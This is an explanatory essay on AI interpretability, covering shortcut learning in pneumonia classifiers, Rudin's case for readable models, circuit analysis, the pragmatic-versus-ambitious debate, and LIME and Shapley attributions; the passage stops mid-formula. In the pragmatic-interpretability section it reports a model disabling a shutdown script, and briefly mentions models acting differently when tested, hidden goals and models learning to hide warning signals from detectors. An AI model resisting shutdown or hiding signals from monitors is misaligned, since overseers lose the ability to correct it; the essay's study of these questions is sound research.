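# Understanding or validating model predictions: what interpretability is for

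## Two things to want from an explanation

Interpretability, or explainability, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Its methods produce explanations, such as a heat map over an X-ray, a list of the factors that counted most in a loan decision, or a paragraph of reasons from a chatbot. People want explanations for two purposes: to understand how a model reached its output, and to establish that the output, or the model as a whole, is correct. Researchers often treat these as a single aim, although a method can achieve one without the other.

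### Models and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match the correct outputs, called labels, in a large collection of examples. The trained model can then produce outputs for new inputs. These outputs are called predictions even when they aren't about the future, such as the probability that a CT scan shows a tumour or the classification of an email as spam.

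Training favours any pattern in the examples that predicts the labels. Lipton's magazine article *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a simple example. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, a classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will score well even on new photographs from the same source. Researchers call a signal a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on the task.

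People choose how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, often millions or billions of them, which are too many to make sense of one by one. A model is a black box for someone who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. That depends partly on the person, since even fairly simple models are opaque to users without the right background, as the philosopher Andrés Páez notes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

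One remedy is to build an inherently interpretable model instead of a black box, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. The usual example is a short decision tree, which applies a few yes-or-no questions (is the diastolic blood pressure above 150?) so that a doctor can trace the path to the answer. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. This may be a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the prediction (for images, usually as a heat map), or a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. Language models complicate the division because they can write their own explanations. Many produce a chain of thought, step-by-step text before the answer that readers easily take for a record of how the model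 got there.

The label "inherently interpretable" deserves some suspicion, because a decision tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than a small neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the label as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a component of language models that weights some words more heavily than others. Some researchers took attention weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

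### An invented X-ray classifier

In this invented example, a company trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from hospital A. The classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 new images from hospital A, but on only 600 of 1,000 from hospital B. Staff at hospital A place a small metal tag beside patients on the wards that treat chest infections, so the tag and the disease nearly always go together in A's images. The classifier has learned to output "pneumonia" when the tag is present and "clear" when it is absent. Hospital B does not use the tag, so the classifier outputs "clear" for everyone there, which is right for the 600 patients without pneumonia and wrong for the 400 who have it.

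Real classifiers have come close to this. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

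The team also trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the token, and most other regions of the image also revealed the hospital. The team got stronger evidence by varying the pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals. When the rates were equal, a network scored 0.739 on those hospitals' images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, COVID-19 detectors similarly lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

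### Three questions about one classifier

Suppose a doctor at hospital A has an X-ray with the tag in the corner, and the classifier's output is "pneumonia". To check this prediction, she can examine the lungs in the image or order another test. Learning that the classifier relied on the tag would not settle whether the patient has pneumonia. If 500 of hospital A's 1,000 images have the tag, and 475 of those patients have pneumonia, the classifier is right about those 475 people for a reason unrelated to their lungs.

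For her purposes, a good explanation helps doctors accept more of the right predictions and reject more of the wrong ones. An outline around a cloudy patch might do that, because she can look at the patch herself. A poor explanation can increase overreliance, which means following predictions that are wrong. The hope is that doctor and classifier together do better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* describes the same use outside medicine, where officials who must act on a water-supply forecast look at the explanation first and investigate if it conflicts with what they know. Such a conflict does not show that the forecast is wrong.

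A manager at hospital B who is deciding whether to buy the classifier instead needs to know how often it is right, and under what conditions. This is validating a model, and the direct way to do it is to run the classifier on B's own images and count the correct answers. The result is 60%, and getting it requires no explanation. But a count covers only the conditions of the test, so a company that had tested only at hospital A could report 95% in good faith. An explanation helps with validation if it leads people to failures that the existing tests missed. For example, someone who learns about the tag will think to try X-rays without it.

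An engineer who has to repair the classifier needs to understand its mechanism, the computation that produces its output. The engineer can't learn this from accuracy figures because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical behaviour may compute their outputs in quite different ways. A classifier that really examined lungs could also score 950 at hospital A. A heat map highlighting the tag would help, but it would show only which part of the image mattered, not what the network does with it. Research in mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms that a trained neural network uses to turn its input into an output.

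An explanation of the mechanism has to hold up in experiments on the model. The engineer can paste the tag onto an X-ray of healthy lungs, erase it from a sick patient's image, and check whether the output flips each time. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims about mechanism be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The tag explanation can meet that standard. For instance, it predicts that the model will raise many false alarms at a hospital that puts the same tag on patients with broken ribs.

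Even a complete account of the mechanism would not give the manager the 60% figure, because that figure also depends on hospital B's patients. If only 100 of the 1,000 had pneumonia, the same classifier would be right on 900 images and would still miss every sick patient.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the company now offers a surrogate model as its explanation. The surrogate is a one-line rule that predicts pneumonia if the lungs show a cloudy patch. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every patient with pneumonia has such a patch and nobody else does. The table compares this rule with the true account.

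| Explanation | Same output as the classifier, hospital A | Same output as the classifier, hospital B | Matches the mechanism | Convincing to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch means pneumonia | 950 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | No | Yes |
| Tag means pneumonia | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | Yes | No |

Fidelity is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. The patch rule has a fidelity of 95% at hospital A. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model produced its output. The patch rule is not faithful, because the classifier does not use the lungs. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. The patch rule is very plausible, because it is what a doctor would have said. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, because if every image had contained either both the tag and the patch or neither, the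 rule would have had a fidelity of 100% and still described the wrong mechanism.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst kind of explanation may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might wrongly believe that such an explanation gives the real basis for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also rule out asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

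Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a language model with a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The heat map helps them check predictions even though it does not reflect how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore lists utility, whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as a separate test from faithfulness and plausibility.

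Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that simplifies a model must lose something, so it makes sense to measure whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

### How the aims ran together

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton separated two ideas. Transparency concerns how the model works; in the strictest sense, a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Post-hoc explanation concerns what other information users can get from the model, and it may be informative without revealing the mechanism. Lipton also questioned the word "trust", since if it means confidence that a model performs well, high accuracy should be enough and interpretability is unnecessary. Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when test scores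 leave out something they care about, such as whether a hiring system is legal or whether a model will still work once conditions change. For example, the model's 95% score at hospital A is correct but doesn't show how well it will work at hospital B.

In August of the same year DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI (XAI). DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) attributed the problem of explaining AI partly to AI's success. Early systems reasoned with readable symbols and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed on real-world problems. Machine learning worked better but was harder to explain. The programme aimed to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the new systems. Its typical user was an intelligence analyst deciding whether to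 act on a recommendation. The programme allowed both readable models and approximate models fitted to a black box from outside.

DARPA's explainable AI programme began research in May 2017. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, it judged explanations by how well they helped people, and its measures included users' satisfaction, mental model of the system, task performance and trust. An explanation like the rigged heat map could do well on satisfaction and task performance without being faithful at all. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who are critics of the field, credit the programme in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream, while inherently interpretable models became something of an afterthought. They also distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on a record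 of correct outputs.

In 2019 Páez listed transparency, validation of a system's decision process and users' trust among the stated goals of explainable AI, and remarked that all of them "remain underspecified". Molnar similarly complains in *Goals of Interpretability* that researchers who propose new methods rarely discuss what the methods are for. The vocabulary has not settled since. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) proposes another definition, under which interpretability is mainly a property of a model's form, not of the data or the subject matter.

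There are four positions on what explanations should be for. Some people, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, want the mechanism itself and argue that no serious decision should rest on an explanation that departs from the model's real computation. Defenders of approximate explanations, including Páez, reply that a simplified and partly false account can still give people real understanding of a black box. A third group would validate models through tests and trials, as regulators do with medicines, without giving users explanations. A fourth group values an explanation only to the extent that it helps a person check whether the answer is right.

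## The case for understanding the mechanism itself

People who want to understand a model's mechanism all claim that you can predict what the model will do on untested inputs only if you know what it actually computes. For example, the X-ray classifier from hospital A scored 950 out of 1,000, which lets a buyer estimate how well it will do on similar images. Someone who knows that the classifier's entire rule is "tag means pneumonia" can predict its output for any image, including a photograph of a dog with a metal tag in the corner.

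In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Barez and colleagues point out that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. Test scores also become outdated when a developer updates a model after release, and an account of the model's mechanism can too.

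The claim holds only if the account is complete. If the classifier had a second rule for X-rays of children, someone who knew only the tag rule would mispredict its output for those X-rays without any warning. Researchers can try to get a complete account in two ways, by building a model whose calculation a person can read or by analyzing the parts of a trained network.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

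Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for building readable models. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, limits the argument mainly to decisions that can badly hurt people, such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis. Rudin describes a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates most of the behaviour of the first. If it computed exactly what the black box computes, it would be the black box in readable form, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation that people keep alongside a black box must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin concludes that people who can't tell whether a given explanation is right can't trust the explanation or the black box.

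That last step does not follow if "wrong" only means that the two models give different outputs, because a court could run both on the same defendant and see whether they agree. But comparing outputs cannot reveal a mismatch in reasons, and Rudin's argument is stronger there. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In all the data sets Rudin had worked with, age and criminal history were correlated with race, so a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. The surrogate would have high fidelity but misrepresent how the model makes its predictions. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates summaries of a model's predictions rather than explanations.

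An inherently interpretable model avoids the problem because there is no second model to disagree with. Rudin's example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from court data from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
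- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin compares this list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. The two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Florida data. A defendant can check the list by hand, whereas Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS calculations. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it. As with the X-ray classifier, though, the judge can't tell from the rules alone how often they are wrong, and needs the court records to find out.

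Learning such a list is harder than it looks. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. The number of possible lists is astronomical, and CORELS relies on mathematical theorems to discard most of them unexamined. It took under a minute on the Florida data. Someone who knows the subject must also decide what counts as readable in that field, and many organisations have nobody with the training to do so.

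Rudin proposes a legal rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. She expects companies to resist, since few customers would pay for each use of a rule list that fits on an index card.

### The Rashomon effect

Rudin's proposed rule would rarely apply if simple models were usually less accurate, as many researchers have assumed. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises, but Rudin notes that the chart was not based on data and its axes have no units.

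The statistician Leo Breiman held the same view in a 2001 article. He also described there how a data set often admits many quite different models with nearly the same error rate. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect undercuts Breiman's view.

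The argument starts from the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy is within, say, 5% of the best one's. A complicated function usually has simpler functions close to it, just as a wiggly curve has a slightly smoother curve near it. If the set is large enough to contain a complicated model and everything near it, it also contains some of those simpler functions. A large Rashomon set therefore probably includes a model that people can read.

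Rudin attributes the often large size of the set to noise, meaning that the same facts can lead to different outcomes. If a bank had records of 1,000 borrowers that were identical except that 300 of them defaulted, the best any model could do would be to predict repayment for everyone and be wrong 300 times. A one-line rule would do this as well as the largest neural network. Real records differ, but illness, divorce and luck still decide many outcomes. A complicated model then has few additional patterns to find, and it tends to fit accidents of the training data that do not recur.

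This reasoning supports "often", not "always". In 2018 Rudin said only that she suspected it was true. Her group has since published proofs, which assume that there is enough noise and that the simpler kind of model can approximate the complicated kind. The proofs don't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model in reasonable time. Rudin also probably means more by "simple" than Breiman did, since she includes generalised additive models, which give each factor its own curve and add up the results. In such a model the risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't express.

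The Rashomon effect also limits what we can learn from a readable model. If a hundred different models predict defaults equally well, reading one of them shows how that model works but not why people default. Rudin says in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), that a factor may matter in one good model and not in another. Her remedy is to compute the whole set of good models and look for factors that matter in every one.

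### Credit scores, manholes and pneumonia

Rudin's favourite evidence comes from a 2018 public competition for which the credit-scoring company FICO supplied real loan data. Accounts of the task differ. FICO described it as building models that were explainable and highly accurate. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, a summary on We Count's inclusive-design website, describes it as building a complicated black box and then explaining it, and adds that one team "did not follow the rules". That was Rudin's team, which entered a fully interpretable model. The model resembles questionnaires that add up points within groups of related items and then combine the group scores. According to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), INFORMS's report of a keynote by Rudin, her group matched the accuracy of black boxes on this data even with scoring systems that fit on a single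 slide. The team did not take the top prize, but *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) records that FICO gave its entry a recognition award.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's paper, explains why the model worked. Each of the 23 facts about a borrower was already meaningful by itself, so the algorithm did not have to derive useful quantities from raw data. The team writes that most algorithms perform almost equally well on data like that. The competition therefore provides good evidence about tables of meaningful facts but little evidence about images or text.

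Readable models can also help people find and fix errors in their data. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. On the same data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Power engineers could read the simple models and object to them, which exposed errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm had.

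*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the most famous case. In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern arose because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers couldn't see whether the neural network had learned the same pattern, or what else it might have learned, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read. Caruana's team later fitted an additive model that was about as accurate as the best black-box models. It had also learned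 the asthma pattern, but doctors could see the asthma term and change it.

No test on the hospitals' own records would have caught this fault, because patients with asthma did survive more often in those records, and a low-risk rating for them was accurate. Sending these patients home on the basis of that rating would have been dangerous because it would have taken away the care that kept them alive. Recognising the problem required a doctor's knowledge as well as a readable model.

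### The objection from images and language

All these cases involve tables of facts, but Rudin argued in 2018 that researchers could build readable networks for images too. A rule list about individual pixels would mean nothing to anyone. Her group had added a layer to an image network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To classify a bird, the network scores how closely the bird's head, chest and tail match those typical of each species, and adds up the scores. These networks were as accurate as the ones they were built from. But an ordinary neural network still computes the similarity, so a person can see which patches the network matched without knowing why it counts them as alike.

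By 2025 Rudin had conceded part of the argument. She now separates noisy problems from those where the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Her theory predicts simple, accurate models only for noisy problems, and she accepts that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language. But some image problems are noisy too, such as predicting from a mammogram who will develop breast cancer years later. INFORMS reports that Rudin's team studied a widely used black box for this task and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. The team then built a much simpler model based on that asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well.

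Rudin concedes more in her latest reply, the August 2026 interview with AIhub. She says black boxes are fine where mistakes matter little or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a scan and someone fixes the outline. She also says that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable" and that researchers don't yet know what interpretability would mean for them. Her argument is still relevant to loans, bail and much of medicine, but people who want to understand the mechanism behind chatbots and coding agents have to study networks that nobody designed to be readable.

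### How researchers test a claim about a circuit

Neural networks can solve even easy problems in ways that people would not think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and then subtract 12, but the network used a method based on waves (a Fourier transform), which researchers recognised only after studying the network.

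A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah describes three kinds of object inside a network. A feature corresponds to a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Weights are the parameters that connect features. A circuit is a group of features and weights that work together.

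Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The first step is difficult because a single neuron, the smallest unit of a network, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set of candidates.

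Induction heads are one of the best-understood examples. Suppose a text mentions "Mary Kowalski" and later says "Mary" again. Language models tend to continue with "Kowalski", even if they have never met the name before. In 2021 researchers worked out how a toy language model with two layers does this. It uses two attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another:

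1. A head in the first layer copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Kowalski" now carries the information that the previous word was "Mary".
2. When the model reaches the second "Mary", a head in the second layer picks out the position marked "previous word was Mary" and makes the word there, "Kowalski", a more likely continuation.

To test this account, researchers can disable the two heads, usually by replacing their activations with average values, and observe the output. Suppose the intact model completes 90 of 100 repeated names correctly, but only 18 without the heads. The circuit's necessity score is then 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. Next, they can keep the two heads and disable everything else. If the model still completes 63 names, the circuit's sufficiency score is 63/90 = 0.7. They should also check that disabling the heads does not ruin unrelated abilities,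 since damage to almost any part of a network can lower a score. For a more specific test, researchers can move the marker "previous word was Mary" from "Kowalski" to "Thursday". If the account is correct, the model should now continue "Mary" with "Thursday".

In small models, disabling induction heads damages the ability to pick up patterns from the prompt. The heads appear abruptly during training, just as this ability jumps. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of these heads helped engineers design better versions of another kind of language model. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, and few circuits fully explain a behaviour in models of any size. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

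Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often claim more than such experiments support. They distinguish three levels of evidence, illustrated with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

| What researchers have done | What they may conclude | What they may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Found activations that predict whether the model refuses | This layer contains information about refusal | This layer produces refusal |
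| Changed those activations and seen refusals change | The change affects refusal on the prompts they tried | This is the whole refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new tricks |
| Established what change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The change would have worked in that case | The same change would work on other prompts |

### Information that a network holds but does not use

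The mistake in the table's top row is common because it is easy to find information inside a network. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the network's activations. Even if a probe can predict from a pneumonia network's activations which hospital an X-ray came from, the network may not use that information in its diagnosis. Activations carry a lot of information about the input, and later layers can ignore much of it.

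A complicated probe may even calculate a property itself, using information that the network never used for that purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result from 2025, in which a flexible enough method could match a proposed mechanism to an untrained network with random parameters. They advise researchers to prefer simple probes and to compare them with probes trained on random activations.

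To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers can delete it and watch the output. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the direction along which the probe reads the property, they replace *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*,

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *w*. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the diagnoses then change, the network was probably using the hospital. This isn't certain, because the deletion may have removed other information as well. If the diagnoses stay the same, the network may be using a second copy of the information stored elsewhere.

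When researchers disable one component of a model, others sometimes compensate, so a component the model normally relies on can appear unimportant. A probe can still be a useful alarm without passing tests like this, because an alarm only has to go off at the right time.

### Several mechanisms that fit the same evidence

Even careful experiments may not identify a single mechanism. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two accounts of a network can fit every experiment run so far but predict different results for the next one.

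Explanations of even very small networks have turned out to be incomplete. In 2023 researchers explained how networks trained on group operations (rules for combining things, such as doing one shuffle of a deck after another) get their answers. In 2024 a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covers them. Barez and colleagues conclude that such explanations are the best the current evidence supports and may not be final.

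Rival accounts of a mechanism can agree on the tested inputs and disagree about the untested ones, which is a problem for the claim that a mechanism tells you what a model will do on untested inputs. Reassuring findings are also limited to what was examined. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, when the circuit could be in the other 70%.

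### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By late 2025 these difficulties had divided the field. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks, but it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete understanding. The team said it was disappointed by the field's progress towards that goal, including its own. It now judges its methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks.

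The team changed its mind largely because of sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for most of 2024. It measured progress by how closely a short list of features could reproduce a network's activations. The error fell, but nobody could say what a smaller error was useful for. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built from readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that mark whether a model knows anything about a person or place, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to detect or change. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also draws on work at Anthropic, where researchers subtracted the difference between a model's activations on two prompts to make it less likely to behave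 as if it were being tested.

The team now starts from a long-term goal and picks a proxy task that it can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. It then tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems after being told that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they stopped without looking inside the network. The added sentence fixed the behaviour in the cases the team tried, which is the middle row of the table above, but it left much about the mechanism unexplained.

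In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding how models work. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which shows all at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

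Gao also argues that the ambitious programme has a way to measure progress. Researchers can disable everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how much performance remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of this test, so researchers use weaker versions and tighten them over time. In 2022 the best-known circuit, which chooses the right one of two names to complete a sentence, contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models that it trained to have few connections. This is close to Rudin's approach of building the model to be readable. Gao's next target is a readable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

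A commenter on Gao's essay questions whether full understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argues that the world is very detailed, an AI model absorbs much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Answering a single question about the model runs into the same problem, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. If defenders of full understanding settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter adds, their programme is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Gao grants that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible" but thinks the attempt is worth making.

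The pragmatic programme has its own weakness, because a method can raise the score on a measured task without teaching anyone how the model works. If scores decide which projects survive, true discoveries may be dropped because they fail to beat a simple prompt. Google DeepMind's team warns of a related danger, that people who optimise for a measure end up exploiting its quirks. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they are about to lie. Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception. Developers who train a model against a warning signal may also teach it to hide the signal, according to another reply to Gao.

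The team's answer is to choose tasks that require understanding. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal that other researchers had to discover. Researchers can also use their account of a mechanism to predict which small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. This works if a wrong account would probably lead to a wrong prediction. Joshi and colleagues think ideas from causal inference could help researchers state in advance when success on a task should carry over to new ones.

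The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind's team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop. The team wants to judge ambitious work by results on practical tasks, while Gao wants to judge it by how rigorously it explains the model.

The dispute was still open when Barez and colleagues wrote their 2026 survey, which covers methods up to the middle of that year. They treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as separate lines of research and recommend neither over the other. They think the ambitious programme could be more robust against a deceptive model, but its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings, and it is unclear whether they will carry over to the largest models. The replacement networks that researchers now use to trace circuits can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips,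 even for a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Barez and colleagues suggest that partial understanding with good safeguards may already be enough for ordinary AI services. They also note that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanism will make it safer, but that this remains largely untested.

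## The case for approximate explanations

A bank that has to explain a loan decision this week can't wait for a full account of its model's mechanism, and it may not want to replace the model with a readable one. Defenders of approximate explanations think a simplified account is worth having in such cases, even if it is false in places. Much of the debate concerns two kinds of feature attribution, LIME and Shapley values, which can explain a single prediction of any model using only its inputs and outputs.

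### How LIME works

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016). The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply near any one input, just as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. To explain one prediction, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
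2. Make many altered copies, each with some of the pieces removed at random. In a photograph, a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a small linear model to the recorded outputs. It adds a fixed amount for each piece that is present, and these amounts are the explanation.

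Written as a formula, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the black box and *z* runs over the altered copies. Each copy has weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ (sigma) sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The sum is the total squared error of the simple model *g*, with nearby copies counting most. Ω (omega) is a penalty for complexity, which for text limits *g* to a maximum number of words, such as ten.

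Suppose a spam filter gives the two-word email "free prize" a 0.90 probability of being spam. This email has only four versions, so we can use each one once instead of sampling. The weights are invented.

| Version of the email | Filter's output | Weight | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| free prize | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 |
| free | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| prize | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| (empty) | 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.15 |

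The best linear model is −0.15 + 0.55 × free + 0.45 × prize, where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The user would see a bar chart with a slightly longer bar for "free" than for "prize". The linear model is only 0.05 off for the original email. For the empty email, which has the smallest weight, it gives an impossible negative probability.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on the test set. The explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader can learn something from that list without following the classifier's arithmetic.

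"Why Should I Trust You?" also tests whether LIME picks out the parts of the input that a model uses. The test used decision trees and small linear classifiers, because it is possible to see which words such models rely on. They were trained on book and DVD reviews and could use at most ten words per prediction. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words they had used. This is evidence that LIME's explanations are faithful, but only for models simple enough to be understood without it.

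### How Shapley values work

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based a method called SHAP on them, in which the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output.

The method adds the features one at a time and records how much each of them changes the output. Because the change can depend on which features are already there, it averages over every possible order. For the spam filter there are two orders:

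- If "free" comes first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30, and "prize" then raises it to 0.90. The contributions are 0.20 and 0.60.
- If "prize" comes first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.20, and "free" then raises it to 0.90. The contributions are 0.10 for "prize" and 0.70 for "free".

The Shapley value of "free" is therefore (0.20 + 0.70)/2 = 0.45, and that of "prize" is (0.60 + 0.10)/2 = 0.35. Together they make 0.80, exactly the difference between the full email and the empty one. For *M* features the general formula is

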